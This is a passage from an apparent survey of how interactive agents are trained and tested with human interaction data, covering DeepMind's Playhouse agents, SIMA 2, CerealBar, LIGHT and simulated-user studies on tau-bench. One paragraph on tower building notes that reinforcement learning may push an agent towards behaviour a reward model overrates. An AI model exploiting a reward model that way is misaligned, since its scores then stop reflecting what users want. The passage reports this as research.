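The team's 2021 paper, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, used a larger, multi-room environment called the Playhouse. Episodes lasted five minutes and contained about four instructions each, and the recordings totalled 2.94 years of play. The new agent, MIA, learned by cloning solvers' behaviour and by training on one extra task, matching images to the accompanying language. The team dropped the discriminator reward and the learned setter.

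MIA, trained on the old Playroom recordings, scored 20% higher on scripted tests than the 2020 agent trained with cloning and the extra tasks. This shows how much a better network can improve performance with the same recordings. The team did not compare MIA with the full 2020 agent, which also used the discriminator reward, so the result doesn't show that the reward was unnecessary.

With live setters, MIA succeeded more than 70% of the time, which was 75% of the rate for human solvers. The paper's abstract gives 75% as the success rate, but in the main text that figure is relative to the human rate. The increase over the Playroom's 59% is hard to interpret because the rooms and tasks were different and the setters now rated the interactions themselves.

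The researchers also point out that the setters were not adversarial. They did not look for the agent's weaknesses or try to make it misbehave, and they gave it much the same kinds of task as they had given people. The result might be quite different with people who test or obstruct the agent, as some Overcooked players did.

Five-minute episodes give a setter time to see the agent fail and change her next request, but researchers can't tell from a single success rate whether this happened. If MIA did better on the fourth instruction than on the first, setters may have learned what it could do. If it did worse, its earlier mistakes may have left the rooms in a state it couldn't handle. Setters could hide either pattern by choosing easier tasks, so researchers would also have to give MIA the same instructions at different points in an episode.

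The Playhouse results confirmed that prediction loss is a poor guide to live performance. Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out recordings is lowest, because a network that trains for longer starts to memorise its examples. Every MIA agent stopped at this point did worse with live people than the same agent trained for longer. Larger networks and more recordings also improved live performance, although the larger networks had no clear advantage in held-out loss.

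MIA could recombine what it knew, but it could not act on an unfamiliar command. The original recordings contained no instructions to "clear" a surface, and the agent could not do it. After training that included about one hour of new demonstrations, it cleared surfaces almost perfectly. It needed less than 12 hours of demonstrations to reach its final performance with a new object, a drum. Developers can fill such gaps with little new data once they know about them, but they may not know in advance which unfamiliar things live partners will say or do.

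### Testing without a live setter

Live testing was slow. The team ran about 2,200 five-minute episodes for each agent, and people's behaviour changed over time as they reacted to how good the agents were. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* therefore proposed a substitute, the Standardised Test Suite.

The suite consists of 160 situations from recordings of two people, such as the moment after one person, the setter, has asked the other, the solver, for a ball from the shelf. The agent first goes through the recorded events up to that moment, forced to repeat the solver's actions, and then acts on its own. It makes ten attempts at each situation, and raters judge the videos. This took less than a sixth of the human time that live testing did.

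Once the agent takes over, the setter stands still and types nothing, so the suite cannot test back-and-forth conversation or tasks in which the agent hands the setter something. The researchers considered continuing to replay her recorded actions, as in setter replay, but these would rarely fit what the agent was doing.

Despite this, the suite ranked agents much as live testing did. Its rank correlation with live testing was 0.81, compared with 0.64 for scripted tasks and 0.46 for how well agents predicted recorded actions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

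So a test without a reacting partner can be good enough for choosing between agents. It cannot show how well the chosen agent will do with live partners, because the correlation would be just as high if live setters lowered every agent's success rate by 15 percentage points. The correlation was also measured only on variants of MIA. An agent that was unusually good at recovering from misunderstandings would get little credit in the suite, because each attempt starts where a competent person left off and no partner is there to correct the agent.

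Relying on the suite also changed which agents people interacted with. The team used it to evaluate more than 500 agents, and the best scored about the same as the average human annotator, 73%. But the team's best agent was too large to run in real time, so people couldn't play with it live.

The team suggested letting a trained agent play the setter after the takeover. This setter would respond to what the solver did, but if it learned from the same recordings, it would respond as people do to human solvers. Another remedy is to choose better situations. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used 162 situations drawn from episodes between people and agents. Agents with additional training from human feedback did significantly better on them than purely cloned agents.

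### From the Playhouse to SIMA 2

Google DeepMind later extended this approach to commercial video games. Its SIMA agent, published in 2024, followed hundreds of short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" using the screen, keyboard and mouse. SIMA could not reply, and its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay recordings. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes its successor, which is based on the language model Gemini and can hold a conversation while it plays.

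Human play still makes up most of SIMA 2's training data by volume. In some recordings, one person plays alone and describes the actions afterwards. In others, a setter watches a solver's screen and gives instructions. Unlike in the Playroom, the setter has no character in the game, so she can't get in the solver's way, move an object or stand next to the thing she means.

The developers also cut most of the recordings into short pieces, each with one instruction and the actions that followed. This is a practical way to teach instruction-following, but it separates a setter's next message from the solver's earlier actions. A piece that begins with "no, the other one" is hard to understand without the mistake that caused it.

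The recordings lack the kind of dialogue the developers wanted, so they had Gemini write it. Gemini added replies and private reasoning that fitted the events on screen to a fairly small number of successful examples. SIMA 2's movements therefore come largely from people, while the way it talks to its partner comes from a language model and these artificial examples. People may well respond differently to such an agent than to a silent one, and the recordings of setters cannot show how.

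SIMA 2 still needed recorded play to learn to act. Without training on game data, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model SIMA 2 is built on, completed 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the original SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players. Reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable outcome also contributed to SIMA 2's performance.

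These success rates come from tests in which no partner reacts to the agent. The agent receives a written instruction, and either a program checks the outcome or five raters judge a video. Some tests give a series of instructions, each appearing only after the agent completes the previous one. This is closer to a real session, but the next instruction is the same no matter how clumsily the agent carried out the previous one, and if the agent fails, the series ends with no response from a partner.

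The developers guided SIMA 2 by hand through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a game it had not trained on. A person who knows the agent can therefore get it through a long series of tasks. The result is weak evidence of how a newcomer would fare, because expert users may already have learned which instructions work.

In unfamiliar games, human players more often failed because they ran out of time, while agents failed because they explored poorly. The developers therefore warn against reading too much into direct comparisons. The difference also suggests that a setter used to slow but sensible human solvers would be surprised by an agent that acts quickly and searches in the wrong place. Even if both succeeded equally often, she would see different failures and probably need different corrections.

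SIMA 2 also has counterparts to the Playroom's learned setter and discriminator. To let the agent improve in a new game, the developers had Gemini suggest tasks that seemed achievable and score videos of the attempts from 0 to 100. They adjusted the scoring instructions to make the scores agree with people's preferences between pairs of videos. The agent can learn new skills this way without further demonstrations. But the Playroom's setter imitated what people asked for, whereas Gemini chooses tasks based on what the developers tell it to look for. The score rewards completing a task without unnecessary actions, whether or not a person would have done it that way, so it gives the agent no incentive to return to situations like those in the recordings.

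Newer tests try to restore a partner that reacts to the agent. *HODAgent* (2026) evaluates a humanoid robot in simulation with a "User Agent", a program that plays a person with a given persona and list of goals. The program talks to the robot and can interrupt it mid-task. An episode counts as a success only if the robot completes the task and passes a separate check on how well it served the user.

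A simulated user can test what setter replay and the Standardised Test Suite leave out, such as whether a robot copes when the user changes their mind. But the designers decide how the simulated user may behave, so the test is only as realistic as their idea of what people do with robots. The chatbot experiments by Suh and colleagues showed how misleading an unrealistic simulated user can be.

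## Training on live human-agent interaction

Developers can train an agent on its interactions with real people instead of simulated users. These interactions include the agent's own mistakes and people's responses to them.

### The deploy-and-retrain cycle

The cycle usually starts with an agent cloned from human-human demonstrations. Developers deploy it, record people working with it, identify which of its actions were good, and retrain it. Then they deploy the new version and record again.

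Suppose the Playroom agent carries off the white aeroplane and the setter types "no, the robot". The recording contains her correction but perhaps not the right response to it, because the agent's next action may also be wrong. Someone or something has to judge that action. The setter can press a button as she watches, a rater can mark the video later, or a program can infer from her "no" that she was dissatisfied.

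Developers can use recordings of live human-agent interaction to update the agent, making the actions people approved of more likely. They can also update a human proxy by training it to imitate the setter, the person who gives the agent tasks. An agent in training then practises with a partner trained on how people respond when an agent fails. Or they can update a reward model, a network trained on people's judgments to score behaviour, and use it to score practice episodes that nobody watches.

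Only the proxy exposes the agent to response changes during practice, because it learns from what setters say to a machine. The more realistic simulated user in Suh and colleagues' chatbot experiments was a proxy of this kind. Updating the agent on approved actions mainly helps with state shift, since it teaches the agent what to do after its own mistakes. A reward model can score putting down the aeroplane as progress, but it can't produce the setter's next message.

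### Feedback and takeovers in the Playhouse

DeepMind's team applied the cycle to its cloned Playhouse agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People played the setter in five-minute episodes with the agent. In some episodes, a second person, the co-pilot, watched from the agent's point of view. When the agent clearly failed, the co-pilot took over its body, finished the task and handed control back. During the takeover, the software recorded the co-pilot's actions in the agent's memory as the agent's own, so that the memory matched what the body had done.

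Takeovers resemble DAgger, except that a co-pilot steps in only after an obvious failure, whereas a DAgger expert labels every situation the imitator reaches. The recordings therefore show how to recover from obvious failures but contain less information about the small errors that lead up to them. They are also poor evidence of how setters treat an agent without a co-pilot, because the solver suddenly becomes competent when the co-pilot takes over.

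Raters then watched recordings of human pairs, people with agents, and takeovers, and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went backwards. If the instruction was to put the orange duck on the bedroom shelf, progress included picking up the duck, entering the bedroom, or asking a relevant question such as "The white or the red one?" Picking up something else or wandering into another room counted as a step backwards. Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

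### A reward from moments in the same episode

Reward models often learn from people's choices between two attempts at the same task. The team expected this to work badly in the Playhouse, where two episodes can differ in rooms, instructions and conversations, so they compared moments within one episode instead.

The reward model takes in everything the solver has seen and read up to step $t$, written $x_{\le t}$, and outputs a number $U(x_{\le t})$, the utility. For two moments $t_1 < t_2$ with only positive marks between them, training lowers

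$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(U(x_{\le t_2}) - U(x_{\le t_1})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not the setter's policy. If there are only negative marks between the two moments, the utilities swap places. If there are no marks, training penalises the squared difference between the utilities, which keeps the utility constant. The team left out pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them.

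Suppose the setter asks for a tissue roll on the bathtub, and a rater marks the moment the agent picks up the roll. If the model gives a utility of 0 before the mark and 1 after it, the loss is 0.31. If it gives 1 before and 0 after, the loss is 1.31.

In reinforcement learning, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility,

$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t}).$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one. The agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll, as long as each drop lowers the utility by as much as each pick-up raises it. This reward encourages progress, whereas the discriminator reward from 2020 encouraged behaviour that looked human.

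Human and agent mistakes still don't cover everything that can go wrong, so the team also created a bad example for about a third of the training episodes, either by swapping in the instruction from another episode or by replacing what the solver said.

### Better live results from partners who could not react

The new agent started from the cloned one and continued to imitate human pairs while reinforcement learning raised its reward. With live setters, who gave about 3.5 instructions per episode, it succeeded 89% of the time. The paper reports this as both 93% and 92% of the human level. The agent did significantly better than the purely cloned one and finished sooner. Its gains were larger in moving and handling objects than in answering questions.

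People's judgments were also more useful than scripted checks. The team trained another agent with programs that checked whether it had completed six simple tasks, such as putting one object next to another. It did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from real interactions.

However, the agent still practiced with setter replay, so its partner could not react. The agent could earn a reward for asking a relevant question, but it could not learn to use the answer.

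In a smaller experiment, the team replaced the replayed setters with a cloned setter that could react. Agents trained with it did about as well with live people as those trained with setter replay. They did equally well on an easier test suite, but worse on one made up of instructions that people had written to challenge the agent. The reactive setter brought no visible benefit, perhaps because reactions matter little when most instructions succeed, or because the cloned setter's reactions were too unlike a person's. Cloning one setter from human pairs and another from human-agent episodes, then comparing the solvers they train, could help show which explanation is right.

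### Two rounds of tower building

The team then repeated the cycle for a single task, building towers. In 55,000 episodes, setters asked the cloned agent to build towers from particular objects or in particular places. Raters marked these episodes, and the team used the marks to train a reward model and a new agent. That agent played another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked, and the team trained a third agent using the marks from both rounds.

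Each agent scored higher than the one before, and the last scored higher than people. But these scores come from a test suite for tower tasks, in which no setter reacts to the agent. They therefore do not measure whether people found the last agent easier to work with. Two rounds are also too few to show whether the cycle stabilizes.

The second batch was necessary because feedback is informative only about behaviour similar to that of the agent being rated. If an agent can barely put one block on another, raters will mark every block it stacks as progress, so their marks contain almost nothing about what distinguishes a stable tower of five blocks from a wobbly one. Once the agent builds towers of five, the reward model has to extrapolate, and reinforcement learning may push the agent towards behaviour the model overrates.

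Feedback about single moments can also penalize useful steps. A rater may mark down an agent that takes apart a crooked tower to rebuild it on a wider base, because it seems to be undoing its progress. The team warns that a reward model trained on such marks could make an agent avoid a step that looks bad but is the only way to reach the goal.

### Eleven rounds of CerealBar

Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, ran the cycle eleven times in CerealBar, a game in which two players move through a 3D landscape and collect sets of matching cards. The leader plans and types instructions, and the follower carries them out. In this study, a person always led and the agent always followed. The first version of the agent had learned from 8,790 instructions in 456 games between people.

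Leaders pressed a button to approve or disapprove while the agent was moving, and they could end a hopeless attempt early. Suhr and Artzi matched each press to the action on screen 0.2 seconds earlier, to allow for reaction time. This gave feedback on 63.1% of actions. Passing rewards back to earlier actions raised the share to 82.2%. About 7% of the rewards were wrong in either case.

Each new version trained on the feedback from all earlier rounds, some of which concerned actions that the agent now rarely chose. Suhr and Artzi therefore multiplied the effect of each example by

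$$\min\left(1, \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ is the probability with which the recorded version chose the action and $\pi_{\text{new}}(a)$ is the probability under the version in training. If it has dropped from 0.5 to 0.05, the example counts for a tenth. Without this weight, training could go on punishing an action that the agent had nearly abandoned.

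Over 3,368 games, the share of instructions the agent carried out correctly rose from 66.7% to 82.1%. The average score rose from 3.3 sets per game to 5.3, with most of the improvement in the first six rounds.

The players had also been learning, so Suhr and Artzi released the first version again alongside the last one. They assigned players to the two versions at random and did not tell them which they had. The first version now got 70.4% of instructions right and the last got 83.6%. The first version had not changed, so its gain of 3.7 points since its original release must have come from the players. Suhr and Artzi attribute roughly 20% of the total improvement to people adapting, though some of that share may reflect weaker players dropping out.

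Players' ratings and requests both changed over the eleven rounds.

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with positive feedback | 44.9% | 60.3% |
| Actions with negative feedback | 10.1% | 4.7% |
| Instructions the leader cut off | 15.2% | 8.7% |
| Games after which the leader agreed that the follower had completed every task | 27.7% | 59.8% |
| Instructions that specify one card | 81.5% | 88.7% |
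| Instructions that specify several cards | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| Instructions that mention an object such as a tree or pond | 17.9% | 13.5% |

Instructions stayed at about 8.6 words or word parts, but leaders increasingly asked for one card at a time. Suhr and Artzi suggest that leaders avoided asking for several cards because one mistake could lead to others. Leaders also left more of the walking to the agent. Later versions therefore learned from people who had already adapted their requests to the agent, and requests for three cards at once, which a newcomer might make, had become rarer in the data. Players also knew that their feedback would train the agent, and Treiman and colleagues found in ultimatum game experiments that such knowledge can change behaviour.

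A second experiment compared live feedback with more recordings of human pairs. In each round, one agent received additional human-human games instead of the same number of live ones. Over three rounds, it did about as well as the agents that learned from feedback. A button press contains far less information than a complete demonstration, so the similar results per game suggest that feedback is much more useful because it is about what the agent actually did. A live game also needs only one person instead of two.

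Another agent started with about a quarter of the demonstrations. Its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but players rated only 2% of their first-round games with it positively. Starting with more demonstrations would have prevented much of this early dissatisfaction.

In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021), the agent writes instructions and a person follows them. If the person's route differs from the plan the instruction was meant to convey, the instruction was probably unclear. Much of the feedback therefore comes from ordinary play, though players also answer a few yes-or-no questions.

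### Unpaid players in a fantasy game

CerealBar's players were paid crowdworkers. For *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) attracted more than 13,000 unpaid players with a free, text-based game set in the medieval fantasy world LIGHT. Each player takes the role of a character, such as a thief, and has a short conversation with a character played by a model. The first models were trained on about 111,000 lines of dialogue by paid crowdworkers.

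Shuster and colleagues trained each new model to imitate the players' replies, assuming that an engaged player writes a sensible line even if the model's previous line made no sense. A model trained on players' lines picked a player's actual next line out of 20 options 86% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on the models' own lines. The players' lines can serve as demonstrations because the player and the model do the same job. The same method would not work in the Playroom, where a setter's messages do not show the agent how to carry a robot to a bed.

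The same measure shows how much the live data helped over the rounds.

| Training data | Accuracy on crowdworkers' dialogues | Accuracy on live players' dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' dialogues only | 87.1% | 81.6% |
| The same, plus 50,982 live examples | 87.7% | 84.6% |
| The same, plus another 180,010 live examples | 87.7% | 87.6% |

The model trained only on human-human dialogue was 5.5 points less accurate on dialogue between people and a model. The Overcooked proxies lacked this kind of comparison. Training on live data closed the gap almost completely. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of a machine partner alone, because paid workers and unpaid players write differently. Players used "u" 28 times as often as workers did, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "stab" 8.5 times as often, and they talked less about farms and harvests. Shuster and colleagues attribute this to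 players' wish for excitement.

The players were unpaid, so the cost of live data includes only advertising, not the work of building a game that people want to play. On this measure, each live line cost about a fifth as much as a crowdworker's line. Training on live data gave 83.6% accuracy on live players' dialogues, compared with 80.6% for the same amount of crowdworkers' data. Reaching 80.6% cost over eight times as much with crowdworkers' data as with live data. The test favours live data because it uses the same kind of dialogue, but an agent for these players has to handle that kind too.

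After each conversation, players could go on to another or stop. Training on live data raised the share who went on by 1.3 percentage points, while offering players more ways to continue raised it by 3.3 points. Using a larger model lowered the share by 3.2 points, although that model made fewer mistakes. Crowdworkers who assessed both models for Shuster and colleagues found 5.3% of the larger model's lines repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the smaller model's.

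### Judging an agent by the user's next message

Collecting feedback through buttons or raters takes extra effort, but people often show in their next message whether they are satisfied. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) uses these messages as feedback in a game where a person describes abstract shapes and a model must select the right three to five out of ten. The model's only human-human training data came from 25 games.

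After each round, a copy of the model from before this training classified the speaker's response to each selection as positive or negative. Recognising that "not again" is a complaint is much easier than recognising which shape looks like a bat, so a model that is bad at the game can still judge how it went. In the most successful version, the next model trained only on selections whose responses were classified as positive. The share of games the model completed rose from 31% to 82% over six rounds of about 330 games each. Some of the rise may be due to speakers learning how to describe shapes to the model, as CerealBar's leaders learned what to ask for. Even so, a very small set of recordings was enough to start the cycle.

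*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports that only 1.25% of user messages in WildChat, a dataset of ordinary chatbot conversations, express satisfaction. In 26.51%, the user tries again and comments on the previous answer. The paper's method has a model rewrite that answer to follow the user's comment, then trains it to prefer the rewrite.

The users had been talking to ChatGPT, but the researchers were training a version of Llama, Meta's language model. They kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers between them. Some complaints may therefore no longer fit, such as a request for statistics that Llama's answer already includes. The researchers dropped rewrites that scored worse than the original, which should catch some of these cases. The trained model followed instructions better and suited individual users better. But because the conversations were fixed, training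 could not show how users would have responded to the improved answers.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied user feedback in WildChat and another collection of conversations. Training on the content of the feedback, as well as on whether it was positive or negative, helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

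Because live data are expensive, many developers use a language model to simulate the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this practice on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators on the same tasks.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. They tended to supply all the details at once and complained less when something went wrong. The GPT-4o simulator was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people.

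Four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or sound human gave lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble in following the instructions for their role, not to greater realism. A success rate close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that a simulator behaves like people. In a small trial, adding a description of how simulators differ from people to a simulator's prompt made some features more human but lowered the overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

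Simulators are also unreliable as judges. GPT-5.1 gave the agent higher ratings than people did for being humanlike and for willingness to use it again, but slightly lower ratings for task completion. The results of the benchmark's program, which checks the final state of a database, also often differed from people's judgments. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% successful. An agent trained on either signal would learn something other than what its users want.

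*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users represent some people better than others. The study used τ-bench's retail tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Simulated users were less accurate predictors of success for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

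On tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Part of this pattern would appear even if simulated and real users behaved identically, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by those same five runs. An agent that failed a task five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better on it with any user.

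The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's errors and pay too little attention to vague or incomplete requests.

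Participants in both studies acted out assigned tasks, so real customers may differ even more from the simulators. Still, *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with simulated users in eight environments and reports that they also did well with other simulators and, in some evaluations, with real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents first, then checking with people on a smaller set of tasks whether the ranking holds.

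### The costs of live data

DeepMind's raters marked 364,690 episodes. At five minutes each, that is about 30,000 hours of play, not counting the raters' time or that of the second person in many episodes. If the tower episodes were also five minutes long, the two rounds took about 10,000 hours of play to improve one skill. CerealBar's eleven rounds cost $15,944, or about $4.70 per game.

Live data also go out of date faster than demonstrations. A recording of someone putting a robot on a bed remains a good example however the agent changes, but feedback on one version's mistakes is less useful once the next version makes different ones. A human proxy cloned from games played with one version goes out of date too. The Playhouse, CerealBar and LIGHT projects and Chen and colleagues all kept their original human data in training as they added live data. Keeping the original data can also stabilise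 repeated retraining.

People who dislike an agent leave, so they contribute little data. In LIGHT, between 68.2% and 75.2% of players continued to another conversation after finishing one, depending on the model. If these rates held after every conversation, players would average 3.1 conversations at the lower rate and 4.0 at the higher one, so better models also yield more data.

Differences between players distort the data further. Suppose half the players are patient and start another conversation 90% of the time, while the other half do so 50% of the time. Patient players then average 10 conversations and impatient players 2, so patient players produce 83% of the data. Retraining would fit the agent mainly to people who already tolerated its mistakes. Developers can limit how much each person contributes, as Suhr and Artzi did when they capped each person at about eight games per agent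 in each round, or they can give every person equal weight in training. A cap also reduces the harm that one hostile user can do. But neither measure helps with people who left before giving any feedback.
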